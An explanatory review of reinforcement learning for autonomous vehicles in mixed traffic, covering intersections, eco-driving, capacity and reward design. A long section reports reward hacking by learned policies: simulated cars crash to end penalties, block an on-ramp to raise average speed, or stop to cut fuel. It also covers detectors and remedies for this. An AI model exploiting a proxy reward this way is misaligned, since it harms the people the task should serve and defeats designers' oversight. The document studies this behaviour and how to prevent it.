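At an intersection without lights, a learned policy can use an AV like a red light, stopping it at the entrance so that the human drivers behind it also stop and the crossing road gets a turn. Yan and Wu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections*, found that this behaviour emerged from a reward equal to the number of cars leaving the network minus a penalty for collisions. The AVs let larger groups through on the busier road.

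Their main test had two neighbouring intersections, each with one stream from the south and one from the west. Cars could not turn, and each lane was 100 metres long. The researchers tried 16 combinations of inflow, from 400 to 1,000 vehicles per hour per lane, and AV penetration rates of 10, 15, 33, 50 and 100 percent. Each AV observed the speed and position of the cars at the head and tail of the nearest groups, where a group is an AV and the human-driven cars behind it.

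Yan and Wu compared the learned policy with traffic signals. For each inflow, they searched for the signal timing that let the most cars through, and they left out the yellow phase, which takes up time at real signals. They treated this as the best possible result, because lights can stop traffic at any moment, while AVs can do so only when one of them is at the front. The learned policy came close to this result when a third of the cars were automated, but did worse at 10 and 15 percent and at 50 and 100 percent. Yan and Wu attributed the worse results at low percentages to a lack of control, since 10 percent can mean only three AVs for four incoming lanes. They attributed those at high percentages to the difficulty of training up to 30 AVs together, the same problem as on the figure-eight.

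At a single intersection with traffic from all four directions, a 50 percent share of autonomous vehicles (AVs) did much better than a 33 percent share. Yan and Wu present the work as a step towards controlling cars and signals together, and do not propose replacing traffic lights with AVs.

### Real intersection layouts

Later studies used the layouts of real intersections, with turning traffic and several lanes on each side. The method is weaker there because an AV can hold back only its own lane, and human drivers in the next lane can still enter the intersection and block it.

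*Learning to Change* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by letting AVs change lanes. One policy decides whether an AV should go or stop. If it should stop, a second policy, trained with PPO, chooses its acceleration and lane. In one example, an approaching AV moves into a lane with no AV at the front, which completes a row of stopped AVs across the road. The researchers simulated four intersections in Colorado Springs using the city's turning counts, and compared the average waiting time with that under the city's signal programme.

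| Intersection | 40% AVs | 60% AVs | 70% AVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 229 | no reduction | 1% less waiting | 31% less |
| 332 | 4% less | 20% less | 42% less |
| 334 | 18% less | 58% less | 48% less |
| 449 | 80% less | 79% less | 70% less |

Results vary as much between intersections as between penetration rates. At intersection 449, cars wait 45 seconds on average under the city's signals, much longer than at the other three, so the gain there partly reflects a poor signal programme. At intersection 229, the policy needed about 70 percent AVs to clearly outperform the signals. Adding lane changes cut waiting by up to 54 percent compared with an earlier version that could only tell cars to go or stop, but it helped less when most cars were AVs and nearly every lane already had one at the front.

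Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Efficiency of Mixed Traffic through Reinforcement Learning*, trained one policy for many road layouts. Their benchmark has 444 scenarios, which combine 111 intersections and roundabouts from 20 countries, taken from OpenStreetMap, with several traffic volumes for each. To make the policy independent of the road's shape, they gave each AV only the relative positions and speeds of up to ten vehicles ahead and five behind. They trained on 372 scenarios and tested on the other 72.

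| AVs | Throughput compared with lights | Average wait at intersections | Average wait at roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, with lights | – | 468 s | 205 s |
| 40% | −71% | 475 s | 302 s |
| 50% | −55% | 436 s | 179 s |
| 70% | −38% | 404 s | 119 s |
| 80% | −13% | 332 s | 110 s |
| 90% | +14% | 320 s | 74 s |
| 100% | +64% | 183 s | 9 s |

With learned policies, waiting times are shorter than with traffic lights once AVs make up 50 percent of vehicles, but throughput is higher only from 90 percent. The way waiting is measured may explain the difference, which makes throughput the safer guide. In the reward, a car's waiting time resets to zero as soon as it moves faster than 0.1 metres per second, so if the test used the same definition, a queue that creeps forward would hardly count as waiting.

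The paper's headline figures, 64 percent more throughput and 74 percent less waiting, apply only when every car is an AV, which is no longer mixed autonomy. The 74 percent is also measured against an average wait of 503 seconds under traffic lights for the whole test set. That average cannot be right, because the wait under lights averages 468 seconds at the set's intersections and 205 seconds at its roundabouts. Compared with those averages, waiting falls by 61 percent at intersections and 96 percent at roundabouts.

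The traffic lights were a weak baseline, since many ran on fixed timings that did not respond to traffic. The simulation also omitted right-of-way rules, so its roundabouts lacked the yield rule that most real ones use.

### Saving fuel at intersections that keep their lights

In eco-driving, intersections keep their traffic lights and the AVs adjust their speed as they approach, for example by slowing early so that they arrive on green. Human drivers behind them have to do the same. *IntersectionZoo* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024) is a city-scale benchmark for this task. It covers 16,334 signalized intersections in ten US cities, and varying the season, traffic volume and vehicle types gives about a million scenarios. Lane lengths, slopes and speed limits come from maps and surveys, and the researchers calibrated the simulated human drivers with recordings from city streets.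 They estimate emissions with neural networks that reproduce the US Environmental Protection Agency's standard model.

The researchers tested four common algorithms, including PPO, with a third of the cars automated. A policy earned credit for lower emissions only if the intersection's throughput did not fall. They trained and tested each algorithm within the same city, for both Salt Lake City (282 intersections) and Atlanta (621). All four had many failures, meaning higher emissions or lower throughput than simulated human driving. DDPG, which learns from stored experience, did best but was still far from reliable.

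Two harder tests used only PPO and DDPG. In the first, the researchers tested the policies only on combinations of conditions, such as lane length and traffic volume, that they had left out of training. Simulated human driving did better than the learned policies in almost all cases. In the second, PPO and DDPG policies trained in Salt Lake City did poorly when tested in Atlanta without further training.

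The four algorithms are general-purpose, and they did not include the methods the group has designed to transfer eco-driving from one intersection to another. The result is still a reason to be cautious about single-intersection studies, because the same kind of algorithm that performs well after training on one road can fail when one policy has to cover a few hundred.

### Capacity of an open road

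Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026), in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, examined what happens to traffic when AVs learn only to drive well themselves. Their reward covers the AV's own safety, comfort, spacing, speed and fuel use, but not the cars behind it. They trained the policy on recordings of 938 pairs of cars on Interstate 80 in California, then simulated a line of 100 cars behind one leader and measured the line's capacity, the highest flow it reached at any density.

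With only IDM drivers, capacity was 1,596 vehicles per hour. It rose by 0.8 percent when AVs made up 25 percent of cars, 1.1 percent at 50 percent, 2.3 percent at 75 percent and 7.5 percent when all cars were automated. More than two thirds of the 7.5 percent gain came from replacing the last quarter of the human drivers.

The time gap affected capacity more than the automation did, so a cautious setting on AVs can reduce capacity by more than learned driving increases it. All cars in that comparison aimed for a gap of 1.5 seconds. In a separate test with only learned cars, Kumar and colleagues set 60 percent of them to 1 second and the rest to longer gaps, and capacity was 1,773 vehicles per hour. With 60 percent at 2 seconds, it was 1,508, about 15 percent lower.

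Fuel results depended on speed. On recorded test drives, at speeds above 50 kilometres per hour, cars using a learned policy travelled 29 percent further per unit of fuel than IDM drivers because they spent less time accelerating. Below 50, where most congestion occurs, the difference was 1.9 percent.

### Why intersections need more automated cars

If a share p of vehicles are AVs and the vehicles are in random order, the average number of human drivers between one AV and the next is (1 − p)/p. That is 19 at a penetration rate of 5 percent, 9 at 10 percent, 2 at 33 percent and 1 at 50 percent.

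A row of 19 human drivers does not seriously hinder wave damping, because the next AV can absorb the growth they add to a small wave, wherever on the road the two meet.

At an intersection, an AV has to be at the front of its lane when the other road needs a turn. Yan and Wu's best fixed signal with equal phases switched every 25 seconds, so it stopped each lane once every 50 seconds. In a lane carrying 700 cars per hour, if 10 percent of cars are AVs, one arrives every 51 seconds on average. That leaves about one AV per cycle, with no choice of timing. At 33 percent, one arrives every 15 seconds. Each lane needs its own AVs, and an AV that has crossed can't be used again, so the number of AVs needed rises with the number of lanes.

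Learned policies also face a stronger baseline at intersections than the unregulated human driving on merging highways, because traffic lights work without any AVs. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, removing the lights and right-of-way rules cut throughput by 84 percent. With 40 percent AVs, the learned policy nearly doubled the remaining throughput, but only to 29 percent of the level with lights. Eco-driving avoids this problem because traffic lights still control when vehicles stop.

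Capacity follows a different pattern, since a shorter or steadier gap in front of one car mostly benefits that car's stretch of road. When only some cars are automated, capacity gains are small, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to the remaining human drivers.

### Simulated people on familiar roads

Nearly all of these findings rely on the IDM to simulate human drivers, and the choice of its constants affects the results. Yan and colleagues tested the effect of changing the constants on their hand-written bottleneck rule at an inflow of 2,600 vehicles per hour, without retuning the rule.

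| Simulated human drivers | Humans only (vehicles per hour) | With the rule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 1,476 | 1,787 | +21% |
| Gentler acceleration and braking (1 and 1.5 m/s²) | 1,476 | 1,619 | +10% |
| Time gap of 0.5 s instead of 1 s | 1,696 | 2,040 | +20% |
| Time gap of 1.25 s | 1,456 | 1,632 | +12% |

The rule helped with every setting, but its benefit halved when the drivers accelerated and braked more gently. The default drivers accelerate at up to 2.6 metres per second squared, twice the CIRCLES value. Yan and Wu also expect that real drivers would behave differently once AVs herded them through intersections, a change that no fixed driver model captures.

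The roads in both studies led by Yan are also simplified, with 100-metre approaches to the intersections and no turning traffic. A car that cannot enter because its lane is full is removed from the simulation, so queues never extend beyond the approach. An outflow figure also does not show which drivers had to wait so that others could pass.

Few studies test a policy on roads it never trained on. Xiao and colleagues do not state whether their 72 test scenarios use new layouts or only new traffic volumes on the training layouts. Throughput nearly tripled when they raised the number of training scenarios from 50 to 300, which suggests that training variety matters a great deal.

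Yan and Wu moved their policies from two intersections to a three-by-three grid without retraining. The policies let more cars through than the ordinary signal and priority schemes did, though they fell further short of the optimum than on the small network. But all nine intersections were copies of the type used in training. Transfer failed between Salt Lake City and Atlanta, where the lanes, slopes, speed limits and signal timings all differed.

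## What should the policy be rewarded for?

Researchers who want AVs to improve traffic have to reward them for the benefit to all drivers, including those behind the AV and those waiting to enter the road. But training requires a numerical reward at every step, and policies trained on proxies for the real goal have often learned unintended behavior. In simulation, some AVs have crashed because crashing ended the penalties, and others have parked on an on-ramp because that kept highway traffic fast.

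The goal of CIRCLES was to cut the fuel that all cars burn in stop-and-go traffic. The reward most faithful to that goal would be zero until the end of a run, then equal the fuel economy of all vehicles together (total miles driven divided by total gallons burned). Jang and colleagues rejected this reward as too sparse. A ten-minute run at ten steps per second contains 6,000 commands, and the algorithm would have to evaluate all of them from one number. With a discount factor of 0.999, that number would also be discounted to 0.25 percent of its value at the first step.

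The policy needs a reward that the simulator can compute at every step and that adds up to the real goal, more miles per gallon. Penalizing the fuel burned at each step comes close. The penalties add up to the total fuel burned over a run, so if every run covers the same stretch of road, less fuel means more miles per gallon. But a car that crawls or stops doesn't cover the whole stretch, so it can burn less fuel without getting more miles per gallon.

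### Five versions of the CIRCLES reward

The team went through five versions before the road test. The first four produced accelerations, and the fifth adjusted the car's ACC settings.

| Version | What the reward counted | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the AV's own fuel and its acceleration | cars crashed to escape the penalties and opened very large gaps |
| 2 | the same, plus 1 point per step and a penalty for gaps outside a permitted range | crashes and large gaps continued; most controllers worsened fuel economy; where the AV saved fuel, the traffic as a whole did not |
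| 3 | fuel of the AV and of the 24 cars behind it, acceleration, and the range penalty | no crashes or stopping; miles per gallon up 20% for all cars and 27% for the AV; the AV stayed at the largest permitted gap |
| 4 | the same, plus a small penalty on the size of the gap | reasonable gaps; miles per gallon up 23% for all cars and 27% for the AV |
| 5 (road test) | as version 3, plus a penalty for departing from a target speed | reasonable gaps; miles per gallon up 23% for all cars |

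The crashes follow from the formula of version 1:

r = −c₀·E − c₁·a²

Here E is the fuel that the AV burns during the step, a is its acceleration, and c₀ and c₁ are weights that the designers choose. Neither term can be positive, so every step of driving lowers the total, and the formula has no penalty for crashing. Suppose the reward for a typical step is −0.5. With a discount factor of 0.999, driving indefinitely gives a total of −500, while crashing within the next second gives about −5.

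Version 2 added a constant of 1 per step. In a run of fixed length this would change nothing, because every policy would receive the same extra reward. It matters only when the policy can end the run early, because a longer run then collects more of the constant. But the constant has to outweigh the penalties. If the penalties average 1.2 per step, the net reward is −0.2 per step, or −200 over 1,000 steps, and crashing remains the better choice.

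Most version 2 controllers also got fewer miles per gallon. One likely reason is that the reward counted fuel per second, and a slower car burns less fuel per second even at speeds where it burns more per mile. Where the AV did save fuel, the cars behind it did not, and the reward gave the policy no reason to help them.

In version 3, the AV's own fuel was one of 25 equal parts of the fuel term. The crashes and the stopping disappeared, and the whole line of cars saved fuel. But the team also lengthened the horizon over which training added up the reward and let the policy observe the recent speeds of the car ahead, so the improvement may not be due only to including the followers' fuel in the reward.

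The version 3 policy also kept the largest gap it could without triggering the rule that closes big gaps. At low and medium speeds this was 120 metres, about eight times the gap that the simulated human drivers keep at 10 metres per second. A larger gap can absorb a larger slowdown, and the reward did not depend on gap size within the permitted range. Version 4 penalised each extra metre, and the gaps became reasonable without any loss of fuel savings.

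### The final formulas, term by term

For the controller that outputs accelerations, Jang and colleagues give the reward as

r = −c₁·(E₁ + … + Eₙ)/n − c₂·a² − c₃·[gap out of range] − c₄·(h/v)·[h > 10 and v > 1]

A bracket equals 1 if the condition in it holds and 0 otherwise. E₁ is the fuel the AV uses in this step, E₂ to Eₙ are the fuel used by the cars behind it, h is the space gap in metres, and v is the AV's speed in metres per second.

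The acceleration term makes the ride more comfortable and is also a second proxy for fuel use. Because it squares the acceleration, it penalises short, hard speed changes more than longer, gentler ones. Braking at 2 m/s² for one second and braking at 0.5 m/s² for four seconds both reduce speed by 2 m/s, but the first incurs four times the penalty.

The third term penalizes the policy whenever hand-written rules override its command, so that it doesn't learn to rely on them for braking. The last term is the gap penalty, here applied to the time gap. It switches off in near-standstill traffic, where the time gap is a poor measure of spacing. At 0.1 metres per second, a 5-metre gap is 50 seconds long, and penalizing it would push a car in a jam to creep up to the bumper ahead.

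The two gap terms also prevent what Jang and colleagues call the degenerate energy-optimal solution, which is to stop. A stopped car burns only enough fuel to idle, and on a one-lane road it also stops the 24 cars behind it, which reduces their fuel use too. If the run ends after a fixed time, the cars never have to make up the distance. Even if they did, discounting would favour delay, because fuel burned later counts for less. With the gap terms, a stopped AV's penalty grows as the car ahead drives away, until the gap becomes too large and the override makes the AV accelerate.

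The controller that went on the road has a different reward:

r = 1 − c₁·a² − c₂·(v − v_target)² − c₃·(E₁ + … + Eₙ)/n − c₄·[gap out of range]

The new term replaces the gap penalty. It penalizes the squared difference between the AV's speed and a target speed sent by a central server, so it also penalizes stopping unless the target is near zero. The reward depends on the distance to the car ahead, which the deployed policy doesn't observe. This works because the simulator computes the reward during training, and the reward isn't used on the road.

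These terms left open how much extra travel time is acceptable to save a litre of fuel. The team also tested a network designed for slow traffic in free-flowing traffic, where it cut fuel per mile by 25 percent but drove at 52 miles per hour instead of 72. That is a success for someone who cares only about fuel. The team trained a second network and switched to it above 60 miles per hour, rather than trying to find one reward that worked at all speeds.

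### A fuel model without gear shifts

The fuel term needs a model of how much fuel a car burns at a given speed, acceleration and road slope. An accurate model of one vehicle has jumps, because fuel use changes abruptly when the gearbox shifts, and a training algorithm can exploit them. Suppose a car burns 1.00 unit of fuel per second at 14 metres per second, just before it shifts up, but 0.92 at 13 and 0.90 at 15. Alternating between 13 and 15 then burns 0.91 on average, which is less than at a steady 14 if changing speed uses little extra fuel. The policy would learn to make small waves that suit one gearbox, and the cars behind would have to follow them.

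CIRCLES therefore fitted smooth polynomial functions to the detailed models. These average out the gear shifts, run much faster and represent a class of vehicles better than a model of one make does. The team also made fuel per second convex in acceleration at a fixed speed, and fuel per metre convex in speed at a fixed acceleration, with a small exception where the engine cuts its fuel supply. Under reasonable constraints, this means that driving at constant speed uses the least fuel.

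This makes the reward much easier to train on. But the link between steady driving and low fuel use is then partly an assumption built into the simulator, so a simulated fuel saving is weaker evidence than one measured in real vehicles.

### Blocking the ramp to speed up the highway

An AV that does well on the wrong measure can leave other people stuck at a merge. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used Flow to simulate cars joining a highway from an on-ramp. They used PPO to train the AVs, which observed their own position and speed and those of the cars directly ahead and behind. The true goal was short commutes and small accelerations, but the proxy reward replaced commute time with the average speed of all vehicles.

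Small networks learned to merge while slightly slowing the cars on the highway. Larger networks stopped the AVs on the ramp and never let them merge. Blocking the ramp can increase a reward based on average speed. Suppose 40 highway cars drive at 20 metres per second when the ramp is blocked, but all 44 cars drive at 17 when four ramp cars merge. Blocking the ramp raises the average from 17 to (40 × 20 + 4 × 0)/44, or 18.2, even though the people in the four ramp cars never arrive.

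Average speed is a safe reward on a ring because the same cars stay in the average throughout and none can wait outside. On an open road, a suitable reward subtracts a tenth of a second for every car at each step, including cars waiting to enter, so the penalties add up to total travel time. The large gains on the merge road in Flow's standard tasks are also measured by average speed, which by itself can't show whether they came from delaying cars on the ramp.

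Pan and colleagues sort faulty rewards into three categories:

- **Misweighting:** the proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance.
- **Ontological misspecification:** the proxy captures the same idea by a different quantity, such as speed for commute time.
- **Scope misspecification:** the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time.

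By these definitions, the first two CIRCLES versions had a scope problem because they counted the fuel of only one car in a line of 25. Using fuel per second as a proxy for miles per gallon was an ontological problem.

The researchers tested nine faulty proxies on four simulated problems. The other three problems were pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They varied the number of network weights by a factor of 100 to 10,000 and checked whether a better score on the proxy came with a worse score on the true goal. It did for five of the nine. In four of those cases the true score dropped suddenly at a certain network size, with a visible change in behaviour. Three of the four sudden drops happened in traffic:

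| Faulty traffic reward | Category | True score fell as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| too small a penalty on acceleration | misweighting | no |
| too small a penalty on lane changes | misweighting | yes, suddenly |
| average speed instead of commute time | ontological | yes, suddenly |
| speed measured only near the merge | scope | yes, suddenly |

The precision of the network's commands also mattered. In another traffic test, the researchers kept the network the same and rounded its accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy score about the same but lowered the true score. A reward that works for a small network with coarse commands may therefore fail after an upgrade that seems harmless, and tests before the upgrade would give little warning.

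Checking that a proxy rises and falls with the true goal is not a reliable way to catch a bad proxy. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs per policy and found that it was positive in most cases, even where training on the proxy did harm. It was negative only in the merge with average speed as the proxy.

They also tried to detect harmful policies without knowing the true score. Their detectors compared a policy's commands with those of a small trusted network and flagged large differences. On the ramp-blocking task, where 7 of the 23 policies were harmful, the best detector ranked a harmful policy above an acceptable one 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The other two scored 53 and 55 percent. A detector that did well on one task often did poorly on another, so none was reliable enough to approve a policy for the road.

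### Three attempts to repair the reward

Later researchers have tested remedies on the same merge. Most rely on a reference policy that behaves acceptably, which in traffic can be ordinary human driving.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how people choose proxies. Average speed looks like a good measure because, when people drive normally, high speeds and short commutes go together. The link breaks only in situations that normal driving hardly ever produces, such as cars that stand on a ramp indefinitely. So they train on the proxy but charge the policy for ending up in situations that are rare under human driving:

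maximise J − λ·√χ²

J is the average proxy reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the two policies spend their time. Each combination of situation and command has a ratio, which is the new policy's share of time there divided by the human share. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's driving, minus 1. If human drivers stand still on the ramp 0.1 percent of the time and the new policy does so 20 percent of the time, the ratio is 200, and this one situation adds 0.2 × 200 = 40 to χ². The more common Kullback-Leibler (KL) measure uses the logarithm of the ratio, so the same situation would add only about 1.

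The table gives the median true reward on the merge task over five training runs, in thousands. Values closer to zero are better.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| directly on the true reward | −0.93 |
| on average speed, with a charge for rare situations and commands (χ²) | −1.15 |
| same, with the KL measure | −1.25 |
| on average speed, with a charge for unusual commands only (χ²) | −1.29 |
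| same, with the KL measure | −1.33 |
| none (simulated human driving) | −2.28 |
| on average speed alone | −57.38 |

The policy trained on average speed alone did 25 times worse than human driving. With the best penalty, the policy achieved 84 percent of the improvement that training on the true reward brought. The simpler method, which penalizes only unusual commands and is already used by developers of language models, achieved about 70 percent, so the more elaborate penalty was only moderately better on this task. One variant, which covered situations but not commands and used the KL measure, was unstable. Its median was −1.34 with a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one of the five runs must have gone badly wrong.

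The table also makes the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice, because it shows each one at its best setting of λ, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. A designer who had the true reward could train on it directly, which works best in the table. This is often possible in a traffic simulator, which tracks every car's travel time. The methods matter more for goals that nobody can write down exactly, such as how much closeness or delay other drivers will tolerate.

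The method gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward, which depends on the correlation r between proxy and true reward under human driving. If the policy raises the proxy by g, the true reward rises by at least (g − √(1 − r²)·√χ²)/r, where gains are in standard deviations and χ² measures how far the policy strays from human driving. With r = 0.8, g = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.25. If the policy strays further from human driving to get the same proxy gain, so that χ² = 4, the bound falls to −0.5 and no longer guarantees an improvement.

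Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst true reward that would still have correlation r with the proxy. One can split the true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a part that is unrelated to it. The worst case makes the unrelated part as bad as possible wherever the new policy drives. This gives a tighter bound:

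r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²)

With the same numbers as before, the guaranteed gain is 0.28 instead of 0.25. But both bounds reach zero when g equals √(1 − r²)·√χ², and the largest g that any policy can reach for a given χ² is √χ². For the traffic task, the researchers trained with r = 0.3, so the guarantee holds only if the policy gets more than 95 percent of the largest possible proxy gain for how far it departs from human driving.

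In their tests on five problems, including the merge, the new method had better worst-case scores than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and stayed competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case scores are expected, since the new method trains on that measure. A stronger test drew 1,000 random sets of reward weights at each of several correlation levels. On the merge, the new method had the highest average score and the lowest spread over most of the range of correlations.

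Some of the older method's weakness came from its implementation. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of time shares with a second neural network, which Liu and colleagues found was undertrained. With more training, the older method visited far fewer situations that the reference policy never reaches. A variant that assumed the true reward was a weighted sum of known quantities did worse when the true reward contained a quantity it had not trained on. There is also no principled way to choose r. The evaluation left out runs that entered situations unknown to the reference policy, the runs where blocked ramps would appear.

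People can also correct the proxy by comparing recordings. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, train a policy on the proxy, then show people its recordings next to those of a reference policy and ask which is better. A neural network learns a correction from these answers, which is added to the proxy. Training keeps the correction close to zero where the proxy already ranks a pair of recordings correctly, and mainly lowers the reward of the rejected recording where it doesn't. On the merge, that would remove the credit for parking on the ramp and leave the rest of the reward unchanged. The policy then trains on the corrected reward, and the process repeats.

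Across four problems, this method usually needed fewer comparisons than learning a whole reward from scratch. The exception was the merge, where, after two rounds of correction, it only matched learning from scratch and never had a statistically significant lead over every rival method. It was more stable, though, and did better than the reference policy. Each result is an average of three training runs.

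Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated the answers in these tests from the true reward, with some random errors, instead of having people compare recordings. With real people, the method would depend on whether someone watching two traffic recordings notices the few cars stuck at the edge of the picture.

All three remedies keep the policy near a reference or correct it by comparison with one. This suits merging, because human drivers already merge and the aim is to do it better. It is less suited to tasks where the useful behaviour is something people never do, such as stopping on purpose to hold back a lane at an intersection. A strong penalty for unusual driving would discourage that behaviour along with the harmful tricks.

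### Who pays for the improvement

A policy rewarded for reducing everyone's total travel time can still leave a few people much worse off. If 100 drivers each save 10 seconds and one driver waits 900 seconds longer, the total still improves by 100 seconds. At intersections, where a policy decides which lane goes next, drivers on quiet side roads tend to be the ones who lose time.

Islam and Li (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, added a fairness term for this reason. They simulated 18 intersections in Colorado Springs without working signals, with 40 to 90 percent of the cars automated. Within 30 metres of an intersection, each AV chooses to stop or go, and its reward has three parts:

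r = (own-queue term) − 0.2·(variance of queue lengths) − 0.5·(conflict risk)

The own-queue term rewards an AV for going and penalizes it for stopping, and both the reward and the penalty grow with the waiting time in the AV's own queue. The variance covers the queues on all eight approaches to the intersection and is zero when they are equally long. The third part discourages an AV from entering when cars on crossing paths are about to enter.

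The researchers measured neglect as the longest unbroken period in which the average wait on an approach was above 60 seconds. They ran each simulation for 1,000 seconds and measured the last 500. With traffic signals and no AVs, at least one approach stayed above that threshold for the full 500 seconds. With an earlier learned controller that had no fairness term, the longest period was 270 to 437 seconds, depending on the share of AVs. The new policy reduced it to 139.5 seconds at 90 percent AVs, 72 percent less than with the signals and 63 percent less than with the earlier controller.

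The signals are a weak comparison, because they had fixed timings and could not clear the traffic at all on some approaches. The comparison with the earlier learned controller is more informative, but the new policy differed from it in both its fairness term and its information about conflict risk, so the improvement may not come from the fairness term alone.

Equal queues may also be the wrong target. If the four busy approaches have queues of 0.5 (as a share of the maximum) and the four quiet ones have queues of 0.1, the variance is 0.04. Clearing the quiet queues raises it to 0.063, while shortening the busy ones to 0.4 lowers it to 0.023. The fairness term therefore favours the busy roads until a neglected queue has grown long. Only the own-queue term encourages serving a single car on a side road, and it helps only if that car's queue contains an AV. A penalty on the longest individual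 wait would match the stated aim more directly.

On a highway, some vehicle has to keep the long gap that absorbs the waves. In the CIRCLES simulations, the AV did this without sacrificing fuel economy, gaining more miles per gallon than the traffic as a whole. Korbmacher, Straub and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Cooperative Driving Strategies for Stop-and-Go Wave Mitigation*, found a more uneven division of labour on a 220-metre ring where every car was automated. All cars shared one policy, trained using PPO with a separate reward for each car. The reward penalized unsafe distances and departures from 10 metres per second and from a desired gap, and gave bonuses for safe distances. Random emergency braking disturbed the traffic during training.

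After training, most of the 22 cars drove close behind one another, and one kept a very long gap. The researchers call that car the buffer vehicle and describe the pattern as cooperation. The reward gives little support for that reading, because it has no term for helping other cars and penalizes the buffer vehicle at every step for its long gap. The policy may have learned to respond too weakly to large gaps, which happened to be useful. The paper does not report how many training runs ended in this pattern.

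The buffer strategy is better supported than the explanation of how it arose. Korbmacher and colleagues tested it with 20 IDM cars on a 201-metre ring, starting from a jam. When every car had a desired time gap of 1 second, waves persisted and the average speed was 3.66 metres per second. With one car at 4 seconds and the other 19 at 0.84, the waves died out and the average speed was 4.06. (The paper gives the buffer's factor as 7, but these gaps correspond to 4.) Both cases have an average desired gap of 1 second and a uniform-flow speed of about 4.05, so the buffer recovered the speed lost to the waves but did not raise the uniform-flow speed.

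They also proved that one buffer car is the best arrangement in a simplified model. In that model, a ring of cars is stable if the squares of the time gaps add up to at least some number α, and the average speed rises as the sum of the gaps falls. One gap of 2 seconds contributes as much to the sum of squares as four gaps of 1 second, but adds only half as much to the plain sum. With 20 cars, α = 20 and a minimum gap of 0.8 seconds, equal gaps have to be 1 second each, and their sum is 20. If 19 cars keep 0.8 seconds, the last one needs 2.8, and the sum is 18, which makes the average speed 11 percent higher. The proof assumes that drivers react to their own speed and gap but not to the speed of the car ahead, which leaves out one of the two reactions that damp waves.

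The 19 other cars make this possible by following more closely, so they carry more of the risk while the buffer car has extra room. This can't be arranged in mixed traffic, because the human drivers would have to shorten their gaps too. In the IDM example, if the 19 cars stay at 1 second and only one AV moves to 4 seconds, the uniform-flow speed drops to about 3.5 metres per second, which is lower than the cars' average speed with the waves still present.

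## How much of the traffic can the policy see?

The CIRCLES reward counted the fuel burned by 24 cars behind the AV, but the AV's radar faces forward and detects none of them. Most learned highway policies observe little more than the AV's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. In simulation this is often enough, because conditions further down the road usually affect how the car ahead drives. It is not enough when the best response to the car ahead slowing down depends on a cause the AV cannot detect. Data from further away can help, but on a real highway it arrives minutes late and averaged over hundreds of metres.

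### What the sensors leave out

| Hidden from the AV | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| traffic beyond the car ahead | determines whether a slowdown lasts ten seconds or half an hour |
| the cars behind | they are the traffic the AV is supposed to help |
| other drivers' habits and intentions | a driver in the next lane may move into the gap the AV has opened |
| what other AVs will do | two AVs that act at the same moment can cause the jam that each alone would prevent |

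The right action for an AV can depend on something it cannot see, such as the number of human drivers behind it. In their study of a simulated Bay Bridge bottleneck, Vinitsky and colleagues imagine a bottleneck that jams if more than 11 vehicles enter at once. At a penetration rate of 10 percent, an AV has nine human drivers behind it on average, so two AVs that go together bring in 20 vehicles and cause a jam. At 20 percent, the average is four, so two AVs bring in only 10 vehicles and the bottleneck does not jam.

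The AVs in the study could not directly measure the penetration rate. A policy trained at 10 percent did much worse at 40 percent than one trained at 40 percent. The researchers then trained policies on rates drawn at random between 5 and 40 percent. These worked at every rate, though not always as well as a policy trained for that rate. One version let through 100 fewer vehicles per hour at 5 percent, but 250 more at high rates.

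Drivers' intentions also mattered. The simulated human drivers could not change lanes during training. When the researchers allowed lane changes without retraining the policy, outflow dropped sharply at low penetration rates because drivers moved into whichever lane an AV had just set in motion.

### One observation, two right answers

Suppose an AV is driving at 10 metres per second, 70 metres behind a car that has slowed to 6 metres per second. The AV's three measurements are the same whether the car ahead has reached a stop-and-go wave or the end of a standing queue.

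In a wave, the car ahead may return to 10 metres per second after ten seconds. In that case, the AV should hold its speed. Its gap shrinks by 4 metres each second until the car ahead speeds up, which leaves about 30 metres, and no car behind the AV has to slow down.

In a queue, the car ahead stays at 6 metres per second, so the AV has to slow to 6 as well and should start at once. At that speed, simulated drivers with the CIRCLES constants keep a gap of 9.4 metres, which gives the AV about 60 metres to lose 4 metres per second, so it needs to brake at only 0.13 metres per second squared. If it waits ten seconds to find out the cause, it has about 20 metres left and needs to brake at 0.39, three times as hard. But if it brakes gently at once and the cause was a wave, it has slowed to 8.7 metres per second by the time the wave has passed, and the drivers behind it have slowed unnecessarily.

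A policy that receives only these three numbers must respond to both cases the same way, and more training can't change that. Training finds the compromise that works best on average, which depends on how often waves and queues occurred in the simulator. If a real road has a different mix, the compromise may work poorly there, and tests in the same simulator would not reveal the problem.

### A freeway where local measurements were enough

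The best evidence for purely local sensing comes from a simulation of a stretch of Interstate 210 in California, which Jang and colleagues describe as background to the CIRCLES controllers. The study used a calibrated SUMO model of the freeway with a low speed limit at its downstream end. Because the simulated human drivers were string-unstable, the slowdown there sent growing waves back through the traffic. Each AV observed its own speed, its leader's speed and the gap between them, and was rewarded for low fuel use.

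The researchers trained the policy only with 10 percent AVs and a downstream speed limit of 5 metres per second. Under those conditions it cut average fuel consumption for all vehicles by 25 percent without lowering throughput. It also saved fuel when the share of AVs was far from 10 percent.

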